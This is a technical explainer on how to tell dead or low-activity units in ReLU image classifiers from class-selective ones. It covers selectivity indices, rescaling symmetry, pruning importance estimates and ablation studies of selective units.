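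Units that rarely fire may be especially uncommon among convolutional feature maps. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Leavitt and Morcos found that almost every feature map was active on almost every image. A feature map can fire at many positions, so it is less likely to be silent on an image than a unit in a fully connected layer.

### Why training produces selective units

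A ReLU unit learns only from the images on which it fires, which may also help make live units selective. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) describe how training adjusts each unit's weights to suit only the images that already activate it.

One experiment measured what share of each class's images activated each unit in a network that reads handwritten digits, with ten hidden layers of 100 units. In the first two layers, most units fired on some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, a unit fired on virtually all images of a class or on none. Whole layers showed the same trend. Almost every test image produced its own pattern of active and silent units in the first two layers, but in the later layers of sufficiently large networks, nearly all images of a class produced the same pattern.

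*Topological Neural Collapse* reports the same kind of on-or-off behaviour in the last hidden layer of fully connected networks late in training. On CIFAR-10, 51 percent of the layer's 4,096 units were silent on every training image of at least one class but fired for at least one other class. The share was 60 percent on handwritten digits and 79 percent on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was nearly 100 percent, and only 161 units were silent for fewer than a fifth of the classes. Many of these units may still be active overall, since a unit that is silent for 20 classes can fire for the other 80.

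The paper suggests a possible reason but does not test it. Late in training, a layer's outputs for images of one class cluster tightly around the class average, and theoretical models of ReLU layers predict that the averages of different classes will overlap little. Because ReLU outputs cannot be negative, two averages can avoid overlapping only if the units active for one class are silent for the other.

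Selective units are most common near the output. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the selectivity index as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. A unit with low activity is therefore more likely to be selective if it is in a late layer than in an early one.

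Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained without batch normalisation had many highly selective feature maps and some dead ones, whereas networks trained with it had much lower selectivity. So in a network without batch normalisation, a unit whose activity looks flat could plausibly be either highly selective or dead.

### High scores from a few firings

A nearly dead unit can also score high by accident. Take a dataset with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and a unit that fires on only three of the 50,000 images, each from a different class, with the same output *a*. Its mean is *a*/50 for each of those three classes and 0 for the others. One of the three counts as the top class, so *T* = *a*/50. The other two are averaged with 997 zeros, so *R* = (2/999) × *a*/50. The index is

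(1 − 2/999) / (1 + 2/999) = 997/1001 ≈ 0.996.

This unit shows no preference for any class. Three images picked at random from this dataset come from three different classes 99.7 percent of the time, so a unit that fired on three random images would nearly always get this score. A unit that fired equally strongly on 100 random images would still usually score about 0.91, because two of the images are likely to come from the same class.

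Scores like these are hard to distinguish from real selectivity using the index alone. Gale and colleagues constructed an example of a unit that responds to one image out of a thousand and scores 1.0, the same as a unit that responds strongly to every image of one class and to nothing else. They point out that a high score may come from responses to a small subset of a class, especially when most images do not activate the unit.

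Another measure, precision, exposes this problem. It is the largest share that any one class has among the images that activate a unit most strongly. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else in the CIFAR-10 test set. Its selectivity index is 1, but its precision over the top 1,000 images is only 0.11. Those 1,000 consist of the ten cats and 990 images with an output of zero. About a tenth of the 990 are also cats, so the total is roughly 109 cats.

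Leavitt and Morcos also worried that rewarding selectivity during training might simply produce units that are silent on most images and respond weakly to the rest, so they counted the units that were silent on at least half the images. In the ResNet-18, these exceeded a tenth of all units only when the reward was extremely strong. In the ResNet-20, they became more common as the reward grew, but at a moderate setting most units still responded to over 80 percent of the images.

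When there are many classes, a unit can also score high while responding to a large number of them. If it is equally active for *k* of *C* classes and silent for the others, its index is

(*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2).

A unit that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes scores 0.82 on the selectivity index, so a high score does not mean that a unit responds to only one class. Gale and colleagues found evidence of this in AlexNet by recomputing each unit's index with the class that had the second-highest mean activation in place of the top class. In the first fully connected layer, the average fell only from 0.844 to 0.821. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the largest group among the images that activated it most, so calling it a maypole detector would be misleading.

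*An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects whiskers, which may be very important for recognising cats but look unimportant when its importance is averaged over all classes. The paper therefore estimated each neuron's importance for every class separately. But ranking neurons by their highest class score led to lower overall accuracy, because a high score for one class was enough to make a neuron seem more important than it was.

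The index is therefore best reported with the number of firings. A score of 0.996 from three images is almost no evidence of selectivity. In a dataset with 50 images per class, the invented unit would fire on about 30 images, all from the same class, which could hardly happen by chance. Checking separate halves of the data can settle less obvious cases. Even a well-supported score describes only what a unit responds to, and ablation is needed to test whether the network depends on the unit.

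### Published plots by class

A unit that fired on every image of 100 ImageNet classes and on nothing else would output zero 90 percent of the time, yet it would separate those classes perfectly from the other 900. Researchers who study low activity often ignore classes. *Network Trimming* (2016), a pruning paper, found 631 neurons in the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 that output zero more than 90 percent of the time, and it assumes that such neurons contribute very little to the final result. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) describes the same reasoning for filters with a very low mean activation, which supposedly add little discriminatory power because they rarely fire for any input.

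Few plots of activity by class seem to focus on units with low overall activity. The plot by Davel and colleagues covers every unit in their network, but it has only ten classes, so even a unit that fires only on images of one class, and on all of them, has a firing fraction of about 10 percent. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) includes a similar chart, called a firing matrix, for units that are either on or off. Some of these units fired on every image of certain classes and on no image of certain others.

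*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) finds the most selective neuron for each of the hundred fine-grained classes in CIFAR-100 and shows how the distribution of its pre-activations changes during training. In the clearest case, the pre-activations for rockets gradually separated from those for other images in the same broader category, although nothing in the training procedure was designed to separate them. Pre-activations are more informative than outputs here because they also show how far below zero they fall for images that don't activate the neuron. But these neurons were chosen for their selectivity, and they don't necessarily have low overall activity.

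The most detailed example is a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer that Gale and colleagues plotted image by image. It output zero on about 83 percent of the images but averaged 39 on pictures of monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index was 0.92, which means its overall average was roughly 4 percent of its monarch average. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 were monarchs.

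Yet the unit did not detect butterflies reliably. It output zero on 72 of the 1,241 monarch images, and monarchs made up less than 1% of the images on which it fired. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch images than in others. A plot of the unit's activity would show a fairly low line and would not reveal its strong response to butterflies.

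## What does a unit's activity leave out about its effect on the output?

A unit's activity leaves out its outgoing weights, which multiply the activity before it reaches the next layer. A small activity with large outgoing weights can have the same effect as a large activity with small ones. In a ReLU network, you can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output.

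### The same network with a quieter unit

Take a ReLU unit with pre-activation *z*, output *h*, and a weight *v* connecting it to a unit in the next layer. Multiply all its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number *s*. The pre-activation becomes *sz*, which has the same sign as *z*, so the output becomes

max(0, *sz*) = *s* × max(0, *z*) = *sh*.

Now divide every outgoing weight by *s*. The next layer receives

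(*v*/*s*) × *sh* = *vh*,

exactly as before. This holds for every input, so the two networks compute the same function. *Path-SGD* (2015) states the property for any hidden ReLU unit, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) works through the smallest case, a network with a single hidden unit. The bias has to change along with the weights, because otherwise the unit would start firing at a different point.

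The table applies a factor of 0.01 to an invented unit with two inputs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 2 and −1 | 0.02 and −0.01 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Output on the inputs (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Outgoing weight | 1.5 | 150 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 3 | 3 |
| Mean activation over all images | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Under Norton's rule that a live unit must have a mean above 0.01, this unit would now count as dead, though none of the network's answers has changed. A smaller factor would bring the mean as close to zero as you like. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) say it is reasonable to assume that a feature detector with small activations is unimportant for the task. That assumption also needs a condition on the outgoing weights.

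Feature maps can also be rescaled, since multiplying a filter and its bias by *s* multiplies the output at every position by *s*. This works for leaky ReLU too, but not for tanh or GELU, because multiplying their input by *s* does not generally multiply their output by *s*. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists networks with batch normalisation among those with a scaling symmetry. In these networks, normalisation cancels any change in the size of a unit's incoming weights, so you would reduce the unit's activity by shrinking its learned scale and offset by the same factor instead.

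The two networks are equivalent only until the next training step. After rescaling by 0.01, the unit's incoming weights are a hundred times smaller, but their gradients are a hundred times larger. *Path-SGD* gives an example in which two equivalent networks compute very different functions after one update. Weight decay also discourages extreme scales, because its penalty for a given product of incoming and outgoing weights is lowest when the two are about the same size. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce an outgoing weight of 150. The rescaling argument proves that a low mean doesn't guarantee a small effect, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks contain units with a low mean and a large effect.

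### Measures that survive rescaling

If two networks compute the same function, a measure of what a unit does should give the same value in both.

| Measure | Change when the unit is rescaled by *s* |
|---|---|
| Firing fraction | none |
| Mean activation | multiplied by *s* |
| Variance of the output | multiplied by *s*² |
| Size of the incoming weights | multiplied by *s* |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the output | divided by *s* |
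| Output times its gradient | none |
| Variance times squared size of the outgoing weights | none |

Dividing a unit's mean activation by its layer's average doesn't remove the effect of rescaling, because each unit can be rescaled by a different factor. Rescaling doesn't change the fraction of inputs on which a unit fires, because it never changes the sign of a pre-activation. But that fraction doesn't measure the unit's effect on the output either, since it is the same whether the outgoing weights are large or zero.

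Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much rescaling can change a ranking of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Asiaee multiplied each unit's output by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, which left the class scores the same to within 10⁻⁵. When the units were ranked by variance and the top half kept, the selections before and after rescaling shared about half their units. Their overlap (units in both selections divided by units in either) was 0.35, close to the roughly 0.33 expected from two random halves. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was 0.37. Ranking by variance multiplied by the squared size of the outgoing weights selected the same units every time.

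The experiment shows how badly ranking by variance can fail, but these factors were artificial, so it doesn't measure how badly the ranking usually fails. In the unscaled network, units selected using the two scores preserved the network's behaviour about equally well.

### Estimating what removal would cost

The product of output and gradient has a direct interpretation. Write *L*(*h*) for the loss on one image as a function of this unit's output, with everything else fixed, and *g* for the slope of that function at the actual output. Over a short distance, a curve stays close to its tangent. Setting the output to zero is a step of −*h*, so

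*L*(0) ≈ *L*(*h*) − *gh*,

and the loss changes by about −*gh*. A unit with an output of 2 and a gradient of −0.05 has an estimated cost of 0.1. If you rescale it by 0.01, the output is 0.02, the gradient is −5, and the estimate is still 0.1.

Molchanov and colleagues derived this estimate to choose which feature maps to prune. They average the product over the map's positions, take the absolute value, and average the result over images. The absolute value matters because gradients in a trained network average to nearly zero. If removing a unit would raise the loss by 0.1 on half the images and lower it by 0.1 on the rest, the plain average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 0.1.

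The estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss. The exact change in the loss also includes half the second derivative, taken at some point between 0 and *h*, times *h*². Molchanov and colleagues omit this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expect ReLU to keep it small. With ReLU, the class scores do change linearly with a unit's activity, as long as no unit in a later layer switches on or off. But the softmax loss is a curved function of those scores, and it is flattest where the network is confident and correct.

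Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a lead of 6 over the other, and one unit, whose output is 8, adds 8 to that lead. The loss is ln(1 + *e*^(−lead)), which is about 0.0025, and its slope with respect to the unit's output is about −0.0025. Based on this slope, removing the unit should raise the loss by about 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Removing it actually changes the lead from 6 to −2, so the network gives the wrong answer and the loss rises to 2.13, an increase about a hundred times larger than the estimate.

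A classifier that fits its training data well is confident and correct on most training images, so the estimate can badly understate the importance of the units that produce its most confident answers. It can still be useful for ranking units. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov et al. report correlations above 93 percent between estimates of this kind and a reliable measure of true importance in ImageNet networks.

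The estimate also treats each unit separately, so adding up single-unit scores can misjudge the effect of removing several units at once. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, Asiaee computed the matrix of second derivatives for random blocks of 32 units. The off-diagonal entries, which describe how the effect of one unit depends on another, accounted for about 85 percent of the matrix's overall size.

### Active units that a network can do without

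High activity doesn't prove that a unit is useful either. If a unit outputs 5 on every image and its outgoing weight is 0.4, it always adds 2 to the pre-activation of the unit it feeds. You could delete it and raise the next unit's bias by 2 without changing the network's output. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses this idea to remove units whose output varies little, adding their mean contributions to the next layer's biases.

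Setting the same unit to zero without adjusting the bias would lower the pre-activation it feeds by 2 on every image, and accuracy might collapse. This ablation would make the unit look important, although its output carries no information about the image. The estimate −*gh* has the same flaw, since it also compares the unit's output with zero.

A unit can also vary strongly from image to image and still be useless because its outgoing weights are close to zero. If its output ranges from 0 to 50 and its largest outgoing weight is 0.0001, it adds at most 0.005 to the input of any unit above. The gradient of an outgoing weight is the unit's output multiplied by the error signal of the unit above, so training usually makes an active unit's small weights grow, unless the units above have stopped receiving error signals.

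The third possibility is that another unit does the same job. If two units always have the same output *h*, with outgoing weights 0.7 and 0.3, the unit above receives

0.7*h* + 0.3*h* = 1.0*h*,

and one unit with a weight of 1.0 would do. The copies need not be identical. If the second unit always outputs 3*h* + 2, its contribution is 0.3 × (3*h* + 2) = 0.9*h* + 0.6, so you can delete it, add 0.9 to the first unit's outgoing weight, and add 0.6 to the bias above.

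Real units are rarely such exact copies. Asiaee tried replacing units in the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer image classifier, with weighted sums of the remaining units. Top-1 accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes fell from 84.6 percent to between 2.6 and 4.4 percent, and only further training restored it. Deleting randomly chosen units from the same block did far less harm, lowering accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Much of what these units computed was evidently unnecessary.

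### Dead as replaceable by a constant

A broader definition of "dead" covers the silent unit and the unit stuck at 5 alike. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, defines a dead unit as one that you can replace with a constant without affecting the loss. The *mean replacement penalty* measures how far a unit is from this. For each image *k* in a validation set, compute the loss *L*ₖ as usual, and then the loss *L*ₖ′ with the unit's value fixed at its mean over the set. The penalty is

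Σₖ |*L*ₖ′ − *L*ₖ|.

Because of the absolute values, an improvement on one image cannot cancel a loss on another. Rescaling a unit leaves the penalty unchanged. A first-order version, which replaces each term with |(mean − *h*) × *g*|, takes less compute because it needs only one ordinary backward pass for all the units in a layer.

Evci takes the mean before the activation function. A ReLU unit that rarely fires normally has a negative mean pre-activation, so mean replacement makes its output zero on every image, just as ablation to zero does.

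A unit's penalty can be near zero because its pre-activation is constant, because the activation function maps all its pre-activations to one value, or because its outgoing weights are zero. Evci expects only the second case to last. An activation function that is flat over the unit's pre-activations blocks the gradient, whereas in the other two cases the weights can usually still learn.

To see whether such units develop during training, Evci trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and "attacked" one unit at a time by briefly multiplying the learning rate of its incoming weights. In a network with ReLU and batch normalisation, ten attacks with a hundredfold learning rate sharply reduced the penalty of one filter but failed to kill another. The training loss looked the same either way, so a unit could die like this without a visible change in the loss curve. Stronger attacks lowered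 the penalty further.

Without batch normalisation, most attacked ReLU units ended up with a higher penalty than before, meaning the network depended on them more. One unit died when all its pre-activations moved below zero, and its penalty fell to zero.

The size of a unit's weights or gradient can also be a poor indicator of its usefulness. Some units had a low penalty but very large incoming weights, so pruning the units with the smallest weights would have kept them. Others had a high penalty but received very little gradient. Evci calls these units frozen, and they can be useful even though they have stopped learning. The experiments covered only small networks and a handful of units, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

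Evci also used the first-order version to prune a network that reads handwritten digits, folding the mean output of each removed unit into the next layer. The network shrank from 20,522 parameters to 4,019 during training and reached the same 98.42 percent test accuracy as the unpruned one. Mean replacement worked less well with tanh, where pruning one layer raised the loss by up to seven times as much as with ReLU. The mean is probably a poor substitute for a unit whose output is always close to either −1 or 1.

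For a unit in the last hidden layer, the mean is the constant replacement that changes the class scores least, measured by average squared change. Replacing the output *h* with a constant *c* changes each class score by (*c* − *h*) times the unit's weight for that class. The squared changes sum over the classes to (*c* − *h*)² × ‖*v*‖², where ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The average of this sum over all images is lowest when *c* is the mean of *h*. That minimum is the variance of *h* times ‖*v*‖², the score that held up under rescaling in Asiaee's test.

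Even this score is an average over images. A unit that outputs 5 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.025, nearly the same as a unit whose output is always 0.16 above or below its mean. With equal outgoing weights, the two units get nearly the same score. But on the rare image where the first unit fires, replacing it changes the class scores about thirty times as much as replacing the second.

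Evci's definition avoids this by requiring a penalty near zero on every image in the validation set, not just a small total. This check works only if the unit fires on some of those images. Evci used 1,000 images, and a unit that fires on 0.1 percent of inputs has a 37 percent chance of firing on none of them.

### What follows from a zero and from a small average

A unit that outputs zero on an image contributes nothing to the layer above, however large its outgoing weights are, so removing it cannot change the network's output on that image. Rescaling the unit doesn't change this, because *s* × 0 is 0. If the unit outputs zero on every image that matters for some purpose, it is useless for that purpose.

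A unit with a small average activation can still have a large effect on the next layer. A unit with a mean activation of 0.005 can have an outgoing weight of 150, or it can output 5 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest. To show that a unit's effect is small on every image, you have to show that its largest output times its largest outgoing weight is small compared with the pre-activations it feeds into.

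## What happens to a classifier when class-selective units are removed?

Removing one class-selective unit from a trained image classifier usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on a few classes by ten percentage points or more. Early studies seemed to disagree about whether selective units matter, partly because some measured overall accuracy and others measured accuracy on each class.

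### Damage averaged over all classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether trained networks depend most on their most class-selective units. They used a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all with ReLU. In each network, they ablated one unit at a time by fixing its output at zero for every image, and measured how much the loss on test images changed. They compared this change with the unit's class selectivity index.

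Morcos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each unit's selectivity with the effect of ablating it. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the units in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.095 for the digit network, where ablating many highly selective units had hardly any effect. It was −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that highly selective units may even harm a network.

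On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage caused by removing it came mostly from the early layers. In the later layers, where selective units are most common, the two were unrelated.

Dead units probably don't explain the negative correlation. A dead unit has a selectivity of 0 and removing it does no damage, so it ranks low on both measures and tends to raise the correlation. If the CIFAR-10 network had any dead feature maps, the correlation among its live ones was probably even more negative than −0.428. Dead units could also account for some of the small positive correlation in the digit network.

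### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar experiments but measured accuracy separately for each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in this layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when ablated, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

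Simple arithmetic explains how both results can be true of the same unit. The validation set has 200 images of each scene, or 73,000 in all. A 23-point drop on youth hostels is 46 images, and 46 out of 73,000 is 0.06 percent. You get the same figure by dividing 23 points by 365 classes. The 15-point drop on bedrooms is another 30 images, which brings the total for the two classes to 0.10 points. The overall drop of 0.2 points is about 146 images, so youth hostels and bedrooms account for roughly half of the net loss. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the true share could be anything from a third to all of it.)

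Ranking units by how much their removal lowers overall accuracy can give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by the drop in the worst-hit class. Suppose ablating one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 30 points, and ablating another lowers accuracy on all 365 classes by half a point each. Overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points in the first case and 0.5 points in the second. The second unit therefore looks six times as important by overall accuracy, while the first looks sixty times as important by the drop in the worst-hit class.

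In the AlexNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, in line with the earlier study, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights predicted both losses well.

Averaging over classes explains the CIFAR-10 result less convincingly. With ten classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which would be easy to notice. If the selective feature maps in that network had been vital to single classes, overall accuracy should have dropped noticeably when they were removed. Other units may have been able to perform the same function, or the early layers may have depended more on unselective feature maps.

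Selectivity is also only a rough guide to which class removing a unit will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of 365 scenes a unit's ablation would hurt most, based on the unit's selectivity for each scene. They fitted it to units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38 percent of the units, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guesses, which is strong evidence of a connection.

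### How much of the largest drop is chance?

Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes for any single class. This number is biased upward, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be one that noise has inflated.

A rough calculation gives the size of the bias. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 5 percent of the images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely, so that the unit has no real effect on any class's accuracy. With 200 images per class, about 10 images change, and the difference between losses and gains has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 images, which is 1.6 percentage points. The largest of 365 such differences is typically about three standard deviations above zero, so removing the unit would appear to lower some class's accuracy by nearly 5 points.

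The problem is worse on ImageNet, whose validation set has 1,000 classes with only 50 images each. Under the same assumptions, the largest drop would be roughly 10 points.

The drop of 46 youth hostel images is about fifteen standard deviations in this calculation, so chance can't explain it. Even if the ablation had changed a fifth of the results in every class, the drop would be about seven standard deviations. The classes that lost the most accuracy were scenes with beds, which also makes sense. But a drop of 10 points in an unspecified class is weaker evidence, especially if the ablation changes many predictions.

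To check that the effect was specific to units, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions. A layer's outputs for one image can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Randomly rotating the axes gives new coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of all the units' outputs. Reversing the rotation restores the original outputs, but setting one of the new coordinates to zero first removes a random mixture of the units instead of a single unit.

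In the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18, the largest drops in accuracy on a single class were bigger when units were removed than when random directions were. Both are maxima over the same classes and images, so both are biased upward, and the difference between them is evidence that single units carry information about particular classes.

This baseline is only a partial answer because the bias depends on how many predictions an ablation changes. If ablating a unit changes more predictions than ablating a random direction, the unit's largest drop also contains more noise. The baseline also doesn't show how much to subtract from a particular unit's figure. To correct that figure, you could use half of the images to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure that class's drop. Noise that made a class stand out in the first half would not carry over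 to the second.

### Removing many units at once

Ablating one unit can have little effect if another unit serves the same function. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units one after another, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

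Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used cumulative ablation to measure the effect on overall accuracy. They ranked the units by some measure, removed more and more of them from the bottom or top of the ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing units in random order. Their networks were fully connected and classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, or CIFAR-10 images. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

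Their three measures, all from information theory, use only whether a ReLU unit fires and ignore how large its output is:

- *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the firing is. If a unit fires on a share *f* of images, its entropy is −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*) bits. It is highest when the unit fires on half the images and zero when it fires on none or all of them.
- *Mutual information* measures how much you learn about an image's class, on average, from whether the unit fires.
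- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity* measures how far the unit's firing on one class differs from its firing overall, for the class where the difference is greatest. If the unit fires on a share *p* of that class, the value is *p* log₂(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)].

The table gives the values for some invented units, in bits. All classes are the same size.

| Unit | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
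|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires on a random half of the images | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires on every image of half the classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires on every image of one class in 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Fires on every image of one class in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 10 |
| Fires on 3 images out of 50,000, from three of 1,000 classes | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.14 |

With a thousand classes, a perfect detector of one class gets almost the same entropy and mutual information as a dead unit. Amjad and colleagues acknowledge this and propose KL selectivity to address it. The unit in the last row has a misleading class selectivity index of 0.996, but its KL selectivity is only 0.14 bits, compared with 10 bits for the perfect detector.

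When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit-recognition network together, their results resembled those of the 2018 ablation study by Morcos and colleagues. Removing the units with the least mutual information first did more harm than removing units at random, and far more harm if the network had been trained with dropout, which turns off random units at each training step. Taken at face value, this means a network depends more on its less informative units.

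But mutual information was much lower in the first hidden layer than in the second, so the procedure removed mostly first-layer units and left the second layer with too little input. Amjad and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, suppose two first-layer units carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, while two second-layer units carry 0.6 and 0.8 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Removing the more informative unit in each layer lowers accuracy more, even though the two most informative units in the whole network are the ones whose removal lowers it least.

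Within single layers of ReLU networks, units with high mutual information or KL selectivity were generally more important. One exception was the second hidden layer of the clothing network, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity first did more harm than removing units at random. The results were inconclusive for networks with a sigmoid activation (a smooth function with values between 0 and 1) and for networks with batch normalisation.

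Simpson's paradox could explain the near-zero correlation in the digit network that Morcos and colleagues tested, because that correlation was calculated across all layers together. It can't fully explain their CIFAR-10 result, because they also calculated the relationship within each layer and still found it negative in early layers and absent in later ones. The CIFAR-10 network used batch normalisation, which might be why it didn't follow the pattern that Amjad and colleagues found in simpler networks.

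The clearest evidence about inactive units comes from the CIFAR-10 network studied by Amjad and colleagues. Only about 70 of the 250 units in its third hidden layer seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, but removing the other 180 had a negligible effect, so the apparently silent units were useless. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 units, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the top-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify. Only 100 of those 250 were needed for full accuracy, so many of the layer's active units were redundant.

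Rankings like these score each unit separately, so they can miss information that units carry only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units in a two-class problem that each fire on half the images of each class. On each image of the first class, exactly one of them fires, while on each image of the second, either both fire or neither does. Neither unit alone has any mutual information with the class, but together they determine it. KL selectivity can also mislead when one class is very easy to recognise. Every unit might get its high score for that class, and keeping the top-ranked units could leave the network unable to tell the other classes apart.

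### Training a network to do without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The average covers the feature maps in all convolutional layers. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

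Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. In a network similar to VGG-16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

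Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even with the smallest reward tested. With a large reward, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

Rewarding selectivity killed units in the ResNet-20, and losing them might have caused this decline in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU. No units died, but accuracy still fell sharply as the reward increased, so the loss of units was not the main cause.

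They describe these checks only for networks trained to be more selective. Dead units could also distort the results of the penalty, because training can lower a network's average selectivity by killing units. This probably didn't happen on a large scale in the ResNet-18, whose accuracy improved under a moderate penalty, but checking this would require counting the dead units.

Another possibility is that the class information moved from single units to combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's outputs that made the new coordinates as selective as possible. This maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity hadn't merely moved into combinations of units. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum stayed nearly the same whatever the penalty.

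The effect of penalizing selectivity also depended on which layers were penalized. Penalizing only the first three layers improved the ResNet-18 and had little or no effect on the ResNet-20. Penalizing only the last three improved the ResNet-18 by less than half a point at best and made the ResNet-20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images with much less selectivity than it would normally develop. They don't show that deleting selective units from an ordinary network is safe. A network trained with the penalty can learn another way to recognise bedrooms during training, but the AlexNet trained on Places lost its bed unit after its weights were fixed.

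In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticise researchers for assuming, without testing it, that a property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour. They are criticising studies that treat a striking picture of what a neuron responds to as an explanation of the network, but the criticism applies equally to assuming that a neuron with a flat activity plot does nothing.

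### Selective units early in training

If selective units are largely unnecessary, it is odd that training produces so many of them. To find out why, Ranadive and colleagues studied a burst of selectivity they had seen early in the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity stays high only in the last of the network's four modules, or groups of layers.

They saved the network at different epochs and removed feature maps from one module at a time, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective feature maps did more harm early in training than later. The trend was less clear in the second module. At every epoch, though, removing feature maps at random from any of these three modules did more harm than removing the most selective ones, so the selective units were no more important than average.

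Throughout training, removing the most selective feature maps in the last module did more harm than removing random ones. Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers of a ResNet-50. They ablated one feature map at a time, so redundancy may explain the difference. If several feature maps help to recognise the same class, the network can lose any one of them but not all.

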